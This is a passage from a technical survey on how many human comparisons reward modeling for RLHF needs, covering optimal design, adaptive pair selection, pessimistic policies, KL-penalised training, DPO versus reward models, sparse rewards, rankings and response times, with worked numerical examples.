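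- An A-optimal design minimises tr((nΣ)⁻¹), and hence the plain squared error.
- A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of xᵀ(nΣ)⁻¹x over all candidate pairs. Four times this value is the variance of the estimated reward difference for the worst-estimated pair.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that if the proportions can take any values, D-optimal and G-optimal designs are the same, and the largest value of xᵀΣ⁻¹x under such a design is exactly d. No design can make it smaller, because the average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over the comparisons in the design is tr(Σ⁻¹Σ) = d, and the maximum is at least the average. For any design, 4d/n is therefore the average error on the pairs that annotators compared. With a G-optimal design, it is also the largest error on any pair in the pool.

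Suppose a pool contains a million pairs. In 99% of them, one response has one more confirmed claim than the other and the lengths are equal, so x = (1, 0). In the remaining 1%, the responses have equally many confirmed claims and their lengths differ by 100 words, so x = (0, 1). The developer can collect 10,000 comparisons, and θ\* is close to 0. A random sample contains about 100 pairs that differ in length, while the G-optimal design contains 5,000.

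| | Random sample | Half length pairs (G-optimal) | 9% length pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on a pair that differs in claims | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.00044 |
| Error on a pair that differs in length | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.0044 |
| Plain squared error | 0.0404 | 0.0016 | 0.0048 |
| Average error over the pool | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.00048 |

The G-optimal design reduces the plain squared error by a factor of 25 and the worst error by a factor of 50, but the average error over the pool stays the same. The design in the last column has the smallest average error, 40% below random sampling. How much a developer gains from choosing pairs therefore depends on whether rare kinds of pairs matter more than their share of the pool suggests.

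### A design fixed before any labels arrive

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) uses a G-optimal design to choose the whole dataset in advance, because annotators work in bulk and waiting for each answer before choosing the next pair is impractical. The method starts from a pool of prompts with several responses each, and computes the feature differences for all pairs that share a prompt. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm then finds the design by repeatedly shifting weight to the pair with the largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x, until that maximum is close to d. Annotators label each pair a number of times proportional to its weight, and the developer fits the reward once, by maximum likelihood with a penalty.

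The fitted reward model is judged by its simple regret. This is the largest gap, over all prompts, between the true reward of the best response and that of the response the model scores highest.

The d/n rate leads directly to their bound. Let b be the feature vector of the best response minus that of the chosen one. The model preferred the chosen response, so θ̂·b ≤ 0, and the regret θ\*·b is at most (θ\*-θ̂)·b. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at most

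√(n·(θ̂-θ\*)ᵀΣ(θ̂-θ\*)) · √(bᵀ(nΣ)⁻¹b).

The first factor is of order √d because the covariance-weighted error is of order d/n. The design keeps the second factor at about √(d/n) or less, so the product is at most about d/√n.

With θ and φ of length at most 1 and at least d² comparisons, Scheid and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most

30·((d+2)/√n)·√(log((4n+1)/d^(1-1/d))) + 31/√n.

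They also prove that, for d ≥ 16 and n ≥ d², every method has a regret of at least e⁻⁵d/(4√n), or about 0.0017·d/√n, for some set of responses and some θ\*. This bound holds however the pairs are chosen, so no other design can improve the rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds are too far apart for planning a dataset. Under these assumptions, rewards lie between -1 and 1, so the regret cannot exceed 2. With 1,000 features, the upper bound falls below 2 only after about 3.7 billion comparisons. Scheid and colleagues say datasets usually contain 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons, and even 100,000 comparisons satisfy n ≥ d² only if d is at most 316.

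The method needs the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary picks the responses, the regret of any method can stay above a positive constant no matter how many pairs annotators label. For instance, the adversary could offer only responses with the same value of a feature that matters for a later prompt.

### Large differences or uncertain outcomes?

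The designs above ignore the factor F'(θ·x) in the information matrix, which is reasonable only when annotators are nearly indifferent between the two responses. Otherwise, making x large conflicts with keeping the outcome uncertain.

With a single feature, we can solve for the best compromise between a large feature difference x and an uncertain outcome. A pair contributes x²F'(θx) to the information about θ. This contribution is largest when the reward difference θx is about 2.4, where annotators pick the better response 92% of the time. A pair with a completely uncertain outcome would give no information, because both responses would have the same feature value (x = 0).

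With several features, a pair can have a large x and still have nearly equal rewards, because the features can offset each other. Take θ\* = (0.5, -0.2) from the earlier example, and suppose one response has two more confirmed claims than the other but is 500 words longer. Then x = (2, 5), and the reward difference is 0.5·2 - 0.2·5 = 0. Annotators have to weigh claims against length, so their choices tell us about that trade-off.

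But a dataset of only such pairs can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling θ\* leaves θ\*·x = 0 and so changes none of the choice probabilities. Adding the pair with x = (2, -1) from the same example solves this. With 500 comparisons of each pair, the standard errors are about 0.045 for the weight on claims and 0.023 for the weight on length.

Shen and colleagues compare selection rules that handle this conflict differently. Entropy sampling picks pairs whose predicted probability is closest to one half, regardless of x. The maximum-difference rule instead picks pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. A third rule maximises the determinant of nΣ without using the predictions. They prefer D-optimality with the full information matrix J, computed from the current estimate of θ.

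Finding the best subset of a large pool would take too long, so they approximate it. They start with the whole pool, calculate how much the determinant would fall if they gave a pair slightly less weight, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. In the linear model, this ranks each pair by

F'(θ̂·x)·xᵀJ⁻¹x,

the uncertainty of the outcome multiplied by the variance of the estimated reward difference. The approximation scores each pair separately, so two nearly identical pairs can both get in. In a two-dimensional illustration, the rule often compared many points with a single anchor, which resembles a star graph.

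### What can adaptive selection gain?

To use F' in a design, we need a rough estimate of θ\*, which requires some labels. In an adaptive method, we label a batch of pairs, refit the model and use it to choose the next batch. This can avoid lopsided pairs, which is valuable when rewards are large.

The gain can be larger still if only the order of the responses matters. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, try to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a pool. They point out that D-optimal and G-optimal designs look only at the width of the confidence interval for each reward difference and ignore its position. An interval from 1 to 5 is wide, but it already settles which response is better, whereas an interval from -0.1 to 0.3 does not. Their greedy rule therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

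(half-width of the interval) - |θ̂·x|,

which measures how far the interval extends past zero on its shorter side.

They give an example with d candidate pairs, where the two responses in each pair differ in one feature. All the true weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule based only on widths keeps measuring all d weights equally well, and its analysis gives d/ε² comparisons up to logarithmic factors. The greedy rule stops measuring a weight once its sign is clear and needs about d + 1/ε² comparisons. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 comparisons for the width rule and 200 for the greedy rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

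The rule needs fewer comparisons, but it may leave the reward sizes uncertain. It stops as soon as the data show that the first 99 weights are positive, even if it is still unclear whether they are 0.5 or 2. That is enough to pick the better of two responses, but not for training that uses the size of the reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how the quality of the reward model affects the language model trained on it.

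They give a second algorithm, whose guarantee adapts to the difficulty of the pool. The guarantee's leading term is optimal up to a factor of 1/(8F'(b)), where b is the largest reward difference. This factor is 1.2 for b = 2 and 19 for b = 5. But the other terms are large. With 1,000 features, 100,000 candidate pairs and 95% confidence, the stated formula requires more than 30 billion comparisons for the initial estimate alone. The algorithm also has annotators label all the selected pairs again at the end, because its confidence intervals are valid only if earlier answers didn't influence the choice of pairs.

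For the plain squared error, adaptive selection can't improve the worst-case rate. The proof with sign tests still works if earlier answers influence later pairs. Let each weight be ε or -ε. The KL divergence from flipping the sign of weight j is at most ε²/2 times the expected sum of the squared j-th entries of x. Added over all d weights, these sums come to at most 4L²n, because no x is longer than 2L. However the method chooses its pairs, it has to divide this total among d signs. The same calculation as before then gives a worst-case error of at least

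2d²/(27L²n),

provided that n ≥ 4d²/(9L²B²). A fixed design with equal variance in every direction already has an error of about d²/(L²n) near θ\* = 0. So when annotators are nearly indifferent, adaptive selection can reduce the worst-case error by a constant factor at most.

### Experiments on language-model data

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules with responses from three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, each with 40,000 training prompts and ten responses per prompt. The reward model was a small neural network on top of fixed embeddings, and they applied the design criteria to the features before its last layer. In each round, each rule selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators.

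The evaluation used 2,000 test prompts with 500 responses each, and measured how well each rule's reward model ranked the responses and how good its top-ranked response was. The D-optimal rule and a version that takes earlier batches into account did best, and their results varied less over five repetitions. Smaller batches also helped these two rules. With every rule, the reward model usually learned faster from comparisons between responses to different prompts, and entropy sampling improved the most.

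Zhao and Jun likewise report that their rules beat earlier ones on both real preference datasets and synthetic data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) studies a different problem, choosing a training subset from pairs that already have labels. Its method selects pairs with a small gap between the implied rewards of the two responses. These rewards come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the choices without a separate reward model. On four preference datasets, the selected pairs produced better reward models than pairs chosen by a rule based on reward margins. Such a method reduces training time but not the amount of annotation, and if the selection depends on the labels, the theory for pairs fixed in advance no longer applies.

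In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), an active selection method gave little or no improvement over random sampling in online DPO, where the language model keeps generating new responses for comparison as it trains. The method first chose prompts with uncertain outcomes and then filtered the pairs by reward margin. The paper attributes the result to the variety of the model's responses and to what the model learned in pretraining. It tested only this selection rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from D-optimal selection.

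The example with a million pairs suggests another reason why the results differ. The G-optimal design greatly improved the estimates for rare pairs but left the average over the pool unchanged. Shen and colleagues pick the best of 500 responses, which favours unusual responses, and the rare directions may matter for these. A win rate on typical prompts is closer to an average over the pool. For separate items, random pairs already form a nearly complete graph when n is large, so choosing pairs more carefully would improve almost nothing.

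With fixed features, a developer can check this before paying for any labels. If the largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x in the pool is close to d when Σ comes from a random sample, that sample is already nearly G-optimal. If it is 50 times d, as in the example, a better selection can make the worst-estimated reward differences much more accurate.

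## Does an accurate reward estimate give a good policy?

A policy is a rule that picks a response to each prompt. Training a policy on a reward model shifts it toward responses with a high estimated reward. These may be unlike the responses in the pairs that the covariance-weighted error averages over, so an estimate with a small error can still lead to a bad policy.

### From reward error to policy error

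Let m be the feature vector of the responses a policy picks, averaged over prompts. The policy's average reward is then θ\*·m. Its shortfall is the best policy's average reward, θ\*·m\*, minus θ\*·m.

For any vector v, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the error of the estimated reward θ̂·v:

|(θ̂-θ\*)·v| = |Σ^(1/2)(θ̂-θ\*) · Σ^(-1/2)v| ≤ √((θ̂-θ\*)ᵀΣ(θ̂-θ\*)) · |Σ^(-1/2)v|.

The first factor is the square root of the covariance-weighted error, which is about 2√(d/n) for maximum likelihood near θ\* = 0. The second factor is large when the data cover v poorly, meaning that the compared responses hardly differed in the direction of v.

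If we fix v before seeing the data, the inequality overstates the typical error in θ̂·v by a factor of about √d, because the standard error is 2|Σ^(-1/2)v|/√n. With 1,000 features, the standard error is about 32 times smaller than the bound. But the inequality holds for all v at once, and it is an equality when v is a multiple of Σ(θ̂-θ\*). A policy chosen after fitting depends on θ̂, so its v can be close to such a multiple.

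Let m̂ be the average feature vector of the greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward. By the argument that bounded the simple regret under a G-optimal design, its shortfall is at most

√((θ̂-θ\*)ᵀΣ(θ̂-θ\*)) · |Σ^(-1/2)(m\*-m̂)|.

The second factor can be large in a dataset that wasn't designed this way, and it depends on both the responses the policy picked and the best responses.

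### An example with four responses

Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the greedy policy fails no matter how many comparisons there are. The case has one prompt, four possible responses and θ\* = (-1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every response and is included only so that the weights sum to zero.

Of the n comparisons, n-1 are between a₁ and a₂, with feature difference (0, 1, 0). The remaining one is between a₂ and a₃, with feature difference (1, 0, 0). The true rewards are 0 for a₃ and -1 for a₂, so a₂ wins this comparison with probability F(-1) ≈ 0.27.

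If it does, the first weight affects only this one choice, and a larger weight always makes the choice more probable. Maximum likelihood therefore increases the estimate until it reaches the reward bound. With B = 2 and the second weight estimated correctly, the estimate of the first weight is about 1.36 instead of -1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if a₂ beats a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
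| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | -0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | -1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The greedy policy picks a₁, whose reward is 1.0 lower than that of a₄. Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy's expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every n > 1. For large n the shortfall is about 0.27, because the policy picks the wrong action almost exactly when a₂ wins.

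The covariance-weighted error is very small despite the mistake. The variance of the first feature difference is 1/n, so n times the variance stays at 1 and the information about the first weight does not grow with n. With n = 10,000, the error of 2.36 in that weight adds only 2.36²/10,000 ≈ 0.0006 to the covariance-weighted error, which totals about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues connect the example to overoptimisation, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy trains against a learned reward model. Gao and colleagues observed this effect in 2022. It can happen when, as in the example, a single unlucky choice determines the weight on a feature that the policy then exploits.

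### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues propose judging each policy by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. Choose a radius f such that θ\* is within f of θ̂ in weighted distance with high probability. The upper bound for maximum likelihood gives an f of order √(d/n)/γ. Also choose a reference vector m₀ to measure rewards against. The score of a policy is the minimum of θ·(m-m₀) over all θ within f of θ̂:

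score = θ̂·(m-m₀) - f·|Σ^(-1/2)(m-m₀)|.

The pessimistic policy is the one with the highest score. Its shortfall has a short bound. If θ\* is within the radius, then:

- the true reward of the pessimistic policy, relative to the reference, is at least its score;
- this score is at least the score of the best policy, because the pessimistic policy has the highest score;
- the score of the best policy is at most 2f·|Σ^(-1/2)(m\*-m₀)| below its true relative reward.

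Let Λ = |Σ^(-1/2)(m\*-m₀)| be the coverage coefficient. With probability at least 1-δ, the shortfall is then at most 2fΛ, which is

C·Λ·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

If Σ isn't invertible, we replace it with Σ + λI and add λB² under the square root. Unlike the bound for the greedy policy, this one doesn't depend on how well the data cover the responses the pessimistic policy picks. The same argument works with any policy in place of the best one, so the pessimistic policy is at most slightly worse than any policy that the data cover well.

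In the example, take n = 10,000 and f = 0.05, a radius that contains θ\* in about 98% of datasets. With a₃ as the reference, Λ is √(n/(n-1)), or almost exactly 1. (The paper prints n/(n-1), which makes no practical difference.) The scores when a₂ beats a₃ are in the middle column:

| Response | Score with a₃ as reference | Score with a₂ as reference |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | -3.54 | 0.05 |
| a₂ | -3.64 | 0 |
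| a₃ | 0 | -6.36 |
| a₄ | 0.05 | -6.26 |

The penalty for a₁ and a₂ is 0.05·100 = 5, which more than cancels their inflated estimates, so the policy picks a₄. With only 1,000 comparisons, the radius grows to 0.16, and the policy would usually pick a₃ and lose 0.1 in reward.

The last column shows how much the pessimistic policy depends on the reference. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. Here that is the feature vector of a₂, which appears in all n comparisons. With this reference, pessimism picks a₁ and has a shortfall of 1.0. It picks a₁ even when a₂ loses to a₃, because the penalty of 5 also outweighs a correct estimate. So in their example, the recommended reference makes the pessimistic policy worse than the greedy one. The theorem still holds, but Λ is now about √n, which makes the bound useless.

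Pessimism can't recover information that the comparisons don't contain. It works with a₃ as the reference because a₃ and the best response differ only in the well-measured feature. If θ\* were (1, 0.1, -1.1), the best response would be a₁, with a reward of 1.1. The pessimistic policy with a₃ as the reference would almost always pick a₄ and lose 1.0, while the greedy policy would lose 0.27 on average. Pessimism is therefore best justified when there are good reasons to think the best policy resembles the reference.

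When the reward model is a neural network, developers may not be able to compute the score directly. Zhu and colleagues cite approximations from other areas of reinforcement learning, as well as InstructGPT's penalty for moving the policy away from the original language model. They see their analysis as justifying this penalty, because the penalty keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover.

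### No policy can do better in the worst case

Zhu and colleagues also prove that when Λ is at least 2, no method can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times Λ√(d/n) for every problem with that coverage coefficient. The proof uses d/3 equally likely prompts with three responses each. Every prompt has its own three features, so comparisons on one prompt say nothing about another. For each prompt:

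- a₃ has a feature vector of zero and a reward of 0;
- a₂ has a reward of 1/d + Δ;
- a₁ has a reward of either 1/d or 1/d + 2Δ.

The best response is therefore a₁ or a₂, and picking the wrong one lowers the reward by Δ. A fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons pair a₁ with a₃, and the rest pair a₂ with a₃. With Λ = 10, annotators see a₁ in only 2% of the comparisons. These proportions keep the coverage coefficient at or below Λ whichever responses are best.

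To decide between a₁ and a₂, a method has to tell apart two rewards for a₁ that differ by 2Δ. It has 2n/(SΛ²) relevant comparisons for each prompt, where S = d/3 is the number of prompts. By the KL bound from the proof of the d/n result, the divergence between the two cases is at most

(1/8)·(2Δ)²·2n/(SΛ²) = nΔ²/(SΛ²).

With Δ = Λ√(S/n), the divergence is at most 1, so by Pinsker's inequality any method picks wrongly at least 14% of the time on average over the two cases. Applying Assouad's lemma across the prompts shows that the worst-case expected shortfall is at least about 0.08·Λ√(d/n). This lower bound matches the guarantee for the pessimistic policy except for constants and the factor 1/γ.

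The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times dΛ², but its proof needs many more comparisons. The proof sets the reward bound at B = 1 and requires Δ < 1/(6d) so that the candidates satisfy it. With the chosen Δ, that means n > 12d³Λ².

A more careful calculation improves the condition but doesn't rescue the stated one. When a₁ is best for every prompt, the squared length of θ is

2/d + 6Δ + (14/3)dΔ².

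The last term alone exceeds 1 if n is below about 1.6·d²Λ², while 7d²Λ² comparisons are enough for every candidate to be allowed. For 1,000 features and Λ = 2, the stated condition requires a constant times 4,000 comparisons, the careful calculation 28 million, and the printed proof 48 billion. The stated condition would be enough if B could grow like √d. For a fixed B, the proof doesn't show whether a number of comparisons between dΛ² and d²Λ² is enough.

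### When the best response has a clear lead

The shortfall can shrink much faster than 1/√n if the problem stays the same while n grows. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the expected shortfall can fall exponentially in n. They assume that

- there are finitely many prompts and responses, and each prompt has a single best response;
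- rewards are linear and lie within known limits;
- each pair makes up a fixed share of the comparisons as n grows;
- the compared pairs determine the reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt.

Without the last condition, they show that no method can make the shortfall vanish for every θ\*.

Their algorithm estimates the reward difference for each pair separately, without maximum likelihood. It takes the fraction of comparisons that the first response won, clips it to the range that the reward limits allow, and applies the inverse of F. To estimate a difference with feature vector b, it writes b as a weighted sum of the compared x's and combines their estimates with the same weights. Many sets of weights give b, and the algorithm uses the set that minimises a measure of the variance. The minimum is bᵀΣ⁻¹b, the square of the coverage length from the Cauchy-Schwarz bound.

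For a response that is worse than the best one by a given gap, let b be the feature difference between the two. The algorithm can prefer the worse response only if its estimate of the difference is off by at least the gap. When annotators are nearly indifferent, the variance of a good estimate is about 4bᵀΣ⁻¹b/n, so a normal approximation bounds the probability of this by

exp(-n·gap²/(8bᵀΣ⁻¹b)).

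Chen and Tan define the hardness H as the largest value of bᵀΣ⁻¹b/gap² over all prompts and all responses other than the best. For large enough n, the expected shortfall is at most exp(-n/(C·H)), where C depends on the reward limits. They also prove that the exponent has the right order. For any problem in which one response is clearly the hardest to rule out, there is a second problem with the same pairs and at most eight times the hardness, and no method does substantially better than this bound on both problems.

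The four-response example becomes easy under these assumptions. Suppose 1% of the comparisons, rather than just one comparison, were between a₂ and a₃. With n = 10,000, the greedy policy would pick a₁ or a₂ only if a₂ won at least half of its 100 comparisons with a₃, which has a probability below 0.00001. In the original example, that pair's share of the comparisons falls as 1/n, so H grows in proportion to n and the exponential bound never takes effect.

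The same thing happens in the proof of the lower bound, where the gap Δ shrinks as n grows, which keeps H between n/2 and n. The two results are compatible because the exponential rate applies to one fixed problem, while the bound of order Λ√(d/n) applies to the hardest problem for each n.

For language models the assumptions are hard to meet. The algorithm needs many judgements of each pair to estimate its win rate, but most preference datasets contain only one per pair. A prompt also has so many possible responses that some are bound to be almost as good as the best. These make H very large, even though choosing one of them instead of the best would make little difference. Chen and Tan also prove a bound of order 1/√n that doesn't rely on large gaps.

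### When the policy pays for leaving a reference

In RLHF, developers usually don't train the policy on the reward alone. They maximise

average reward - β·KL(π, π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is a reference policy (normally the language model before this training), and β > 0 is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is averaged over prompts. Policies here are random, so π(a|s) is the probability of response a to prompt s. The best policy for this objective is

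π\*(a|s) = π₀(a|s)·exp(r(s,a)/β)/Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add to 1. It raises the probability of responses with high rewards but never puts all its weight on one of them.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that pessimism is unnecessary for this objective. Their method fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the formula above with the estimate in place of r. To come within ε of the best penalised value with probability 1-δ, it needs at most

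(6/β)·exp(2/β + 1)·K·log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons. They assume that the true reward is one of N candidate functions and lies between 0 and 1. K is the largest ratio between the probability that two responses drawn from π₀ form a given pair and the corresponding probability in the data. Zhao and colleagues had already obtained the rate 1/ε with a pessimistic method. Without the penalty, the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε².

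For linear rewards, we can derive the faster rate from the covariance-weighted error. If we solve the formula for π\* for the reward and substitute it into the objective, the penalised shortfall of any policy π turns out to be exactly

β·KL(π, π\*).

When π comes from an estimated reward, the penalised shortfall equals the variance of the reward error divided by 2β. The variance is taken over responses drawn from a policy between π and π\*, then averaged over prompts. The shortfall is therefore quadratic in the reward error. Near the optimum, a small error moves a little probability between responses of almost equal penalised value. The same error can make a greedy policy without a penalty switch entirely to another response.

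The variance also has to be small under the new policy, and the penalty helps here too. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response is more than e^(1/β) times as probable under such a policy as under π₀, so the variance is at most e^(1/β) times as large. Suppose annotators compare pairs of responses drawn independently from π₀. The variance of the reward error under π₀ is then half the covariance-weighted error, or about 2d/n. Altogether, the penalised shortfall is at most about

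e^(1/β)·d/(βn).

At β = 1 this is 2.7·d/n, or 0.027 for 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons. At β = 0.1 it is 220,000·d/n, which is uninformative at any realistic n. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the factor multiplying K·log(N/δ)/ε grows even faster as β falls, from about 120 at β = 1 to 79 billion at β = 0.1.

A small β is necessary to get close to the best unpenalised policy. The shortfall in reward alone is at most the penalised shortfall plus β times the KL divergence of that best policy from π₀. If the best response has a probability of one in a million under π₀, this divergence is about 14, and keeping the second term below 0.1 requires β below about 0.007. The factor e^(1/β) is then at least around 10⁶⁰. The 1/n rate applies to the more modest goal of maximising penalised reward, so it doesn't conflict with the lower bound for policies that aim at the highest reward.

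Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with linear rewards, six responses and β = 1, in which the policy collected new comparisons as it learned. Greedy sampling accumulated only slightly larger losses than methods that deliberately favour uncertain responses. With β = 1 and moderate rewards, the policy stays close to π₀, so these simulations don't test the settings where the exponential factor would matter.

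### Comparison with direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for π\* for the reward gives

r(s,a) = β log(π\*(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) + β log Z(s).

The Z(s) term cancels in the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore use β log(π/π₀) as the reward in the Bradley-Terry model and adjust π directly to maximize the probability of the observed choices.

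Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two approaches for linear rewards with d_R features and policies of the form π(a|s) ∝ exp(w·ψ(s,a)), where ψ has d_P features. They assume that both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly and, for DPO, that π₀ has the same form and the policy features can express every allowed reward. If we leave out coverage, the penalised shortfall in their bounds is of order

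- √(d_R/n) with a reward model;
- d_P/(βn) with DPO, once n is large enough.

With d_R = d_P = d, the paper concludes that the reward model does better than DPO in small samples but worse in large ones. If we ignore constants and coverage, the two bounds cross at n = d/β², which is 100,000 comparisons for 1,000 features and β = 0.1.

But this difference can't come from the methods if both use the same features. Let w₀ be the weights of π₀. DPO assigns a pair the reward difference β(w-w₀)·x, so substituting θ = β(w-w₀) turns its loss into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. As long as the length limits have no effect, both methods find the same θ̂ and return the same policy, π₀(a|s)·exp(θ̂·φ(s,a)/β)/Z(s). Nika and colleagues present both rates as exact up to constants and logarithms, but the two rates can't both hold for the same policy when β is fixed and n grows. The variance argument above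 suggests a rate of d/(βn), and the theorem of Wu and colleagues confirms the 1/n rate for a separately fitted reward model.

Their coverage terms also hide some of the dependence on the dimension. They use the largest value of |Σ^(-1/2)v| over all unit vectors v, so the data have to cover every direction, not only that of the best policy. In return, their bounds avoid the factor e^(1/β). But if Σ is invertible and the features have length at most 1, this coverage term is at least √d/2, so their bound for reward models is of order d/√n or worse.

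Learning a reward model takes fewer comparisons than DPO when the reward needs fewer features than the policy. Maximum likelihood estimates d_R weights for the reward model and d_P weights for DPO. With n comparisons from nearly indifferent annotators, the large-sample error in the reward differences is about 4d_R/n for the reward model and 4d_P/n for DPO. If d_R is 1,000 and d_P is 10,000, DPO needs ten times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Nika and colleagues expect such gaps mainly in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

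Nika and colleagues also consider rewards that aren't linear in the features. If the best linear reward is within ε of the true one for every response, the bound for the reward model gains a term of 2ε that more data can't remove. For DPO, the extra term is at most of order β·KL(π_w, π\*), where π_w is the best policy of the assumed form. They argue that this term vanishes if β shrinks like 1/√n and the KL divergence stays bounded. Bounded KL divergence is a strong condition. By the identity for the penalised shortfall, β·KL(π_w, π\*) equals the value that π_w loses compared with π\*. If no policy of the assumed form picks good responses, this loss stays positive as β falls, so the KL divergence grows like 1/β. DPO therefore avoids the lasting error only if its policies can express good behaviour that the linear reward can't.

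## Which assumptions change the number of comparisons needed?

The rate d/n is the number of unknown weights, d, divided by the number of comparisons, n, which limits the total information because each comparison adds at most xxᵀ/4 to the information matrix. Fewer comparisons are enough if the reward has fewer unknown weights or if each answer carries more information. More are needed if the answers are noisier. If the choices don't follow the assumed model, the estimate can converge to the wrong value no matter how many comparisons there are.

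### Rewards that use only a few features

Suppose only k of the d weights are nonzero. If we knew which ones, we could drop the other features, and maximum likelihood would have an error of about 4k/n near θ\* = 0. Yao and colleagues study the case where we don't know, and their rate of (k/n)·log(d/k) accounts for having to identify the nonzero weights. There are C(d,k) possible sets of k features, and the logarithm of this number is roughly k·log(d/k). By the argument behind Fano's inequality, identifying the right set requires about that much information from the data. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k·log(d/k) is about 46, while the corresponding factor for a reward that uses every feature is d, or 1,000.

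The lower bound requires k to be at most an eighth of the rank of Σ. The upper bound requires that any 2k features vary independently over the pairs, which is possible even when Σ isn't invertible. It applies to the estimator that maximises the likelihood over all weight vectors with at most k nonzero entries. For reward differences between -1 and 1, their constants bound its squared error by about

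1,300·(k·log(d/k) + log(1/δ))/n

with probability 1-δ. In the example with 99% confidence, this is 65,000/n. The earlier upper bound for ordinary maximum likelihood with all 1,000 features was 6,500/n on average. So the theorem establishes the better rate, but its constants are too loose to guarantee any gain here.

This estimator is also impractical to compute, because it requires fitting a model for each of the 2.6·10²³ possible sets of ten features. A practical alternative subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues prove a rate of (k/n)·log d for this method under an extra condition on the eigenvalues of Σ. Without that condition, they prove only √((k/n)·log d). At n = 100,000, this slower rate gives 0.026 in the example, which is worse than d/n = 0.01. Ignoring constants, the slower rate improves on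 d/n only below about 14,000 comparisons.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of features. In one example from Yao and colleagues, each feature records the presence of one word, so a reward that depends on ten of 1,000 words is sparse. If we rotate the features, the same reward will usually have 1,000 nonzero weights. When the features are a language model's internal activations, nothing guarantees that annotators' preferences depend on only a few of them. Yao and colleagues still report that sparse methods predict better on language-model preference data, so the assumption can be useful even if it holds only approximately.

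### Rankings of several responses

An annotator who has read K responses to a prompt can rank them all instead of comparing two. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case. In this model, the annotator picks each response as the best with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks the best of the rest in the same way until all K are ranked.

Shah and colleagues consider annotators who only pick the best of K items. They prove that the minimax risk is still of order d/n for any fixed K, so K affects only the constants. Zhu and colleagues consider full rankings and prove an upper bound for maximum likelihood proportional to K⁴d/n. This bound gets worse as K grows, even though longer rankings contain more information. Zhu and colleagues attribute the K⁴ factor to a loose proof.

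When all rewards are nearly equal, we can calculate the gain exactly. Picking the best of m responses gives information equal to the covariance of their feature vectors, with each response equally likely. Relative to a comparison of two random responses from the same set, this is 2(m-1)/m times as much. A full ranking consists of such picks with m = K, K-1, …, 2, so it is worth

2·(K - 1 - 1/2 - 1/3 - … - 1/K)

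comparisons.

| Responses | Pairs in the ranking | Value of picking the best | Value of a full ranking | Value if split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 7.9 |

Picking the best response gives at most as much information as two pairwise comparisons, however many responses there are. A full ranking of four responses is equivalent to 3.8 comparisons, although it orders six pairs, because the six outcomes aren't independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking already implies that A is above C.

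The last column shows the method used in InstructGPT, which splits each ranking into pairs and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method also converges, but that maximum likelihood on the whole ranking has a smaller large-sample variance. Near θ\* = 0, splitting lowers the effective number of comparisons by only 6% for four responses and 11% for seven. The standard errors are affected more if the pairs are treated as independent, because a ranking of seven responses then counts as 21 comparisons instead of 7.9, which makes the calculated standard errors too small by a factor of 1.6.

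Rankings are attractive if annotators spend most of their time reading, because one ranking of four responses gives about twice as much information as two separate comparisons, which also involve reading four responses. But ranking is a harder task and needs a stronger assumption, since in the Plackett-Luce model the odds between two responses can't depend on which others are in the set. Both Shah and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues restrict their results to small K because people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cite a recommendation of at most seven.

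### Response times

The choices on a lopsided pair say little about the size of the gap, but the speed of the choices can say more. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence for the better response builds up at a steady average rate, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two barriers and the annotator decides. If the rate is half the reward difference t and the barriers are at 1 and -1, the annotator picks the first response with probability F(t), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. The mean decision time is

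tanh(t/2)/(t/2),

which is 1 for a tie and 0.39 at a reward difference of 5.

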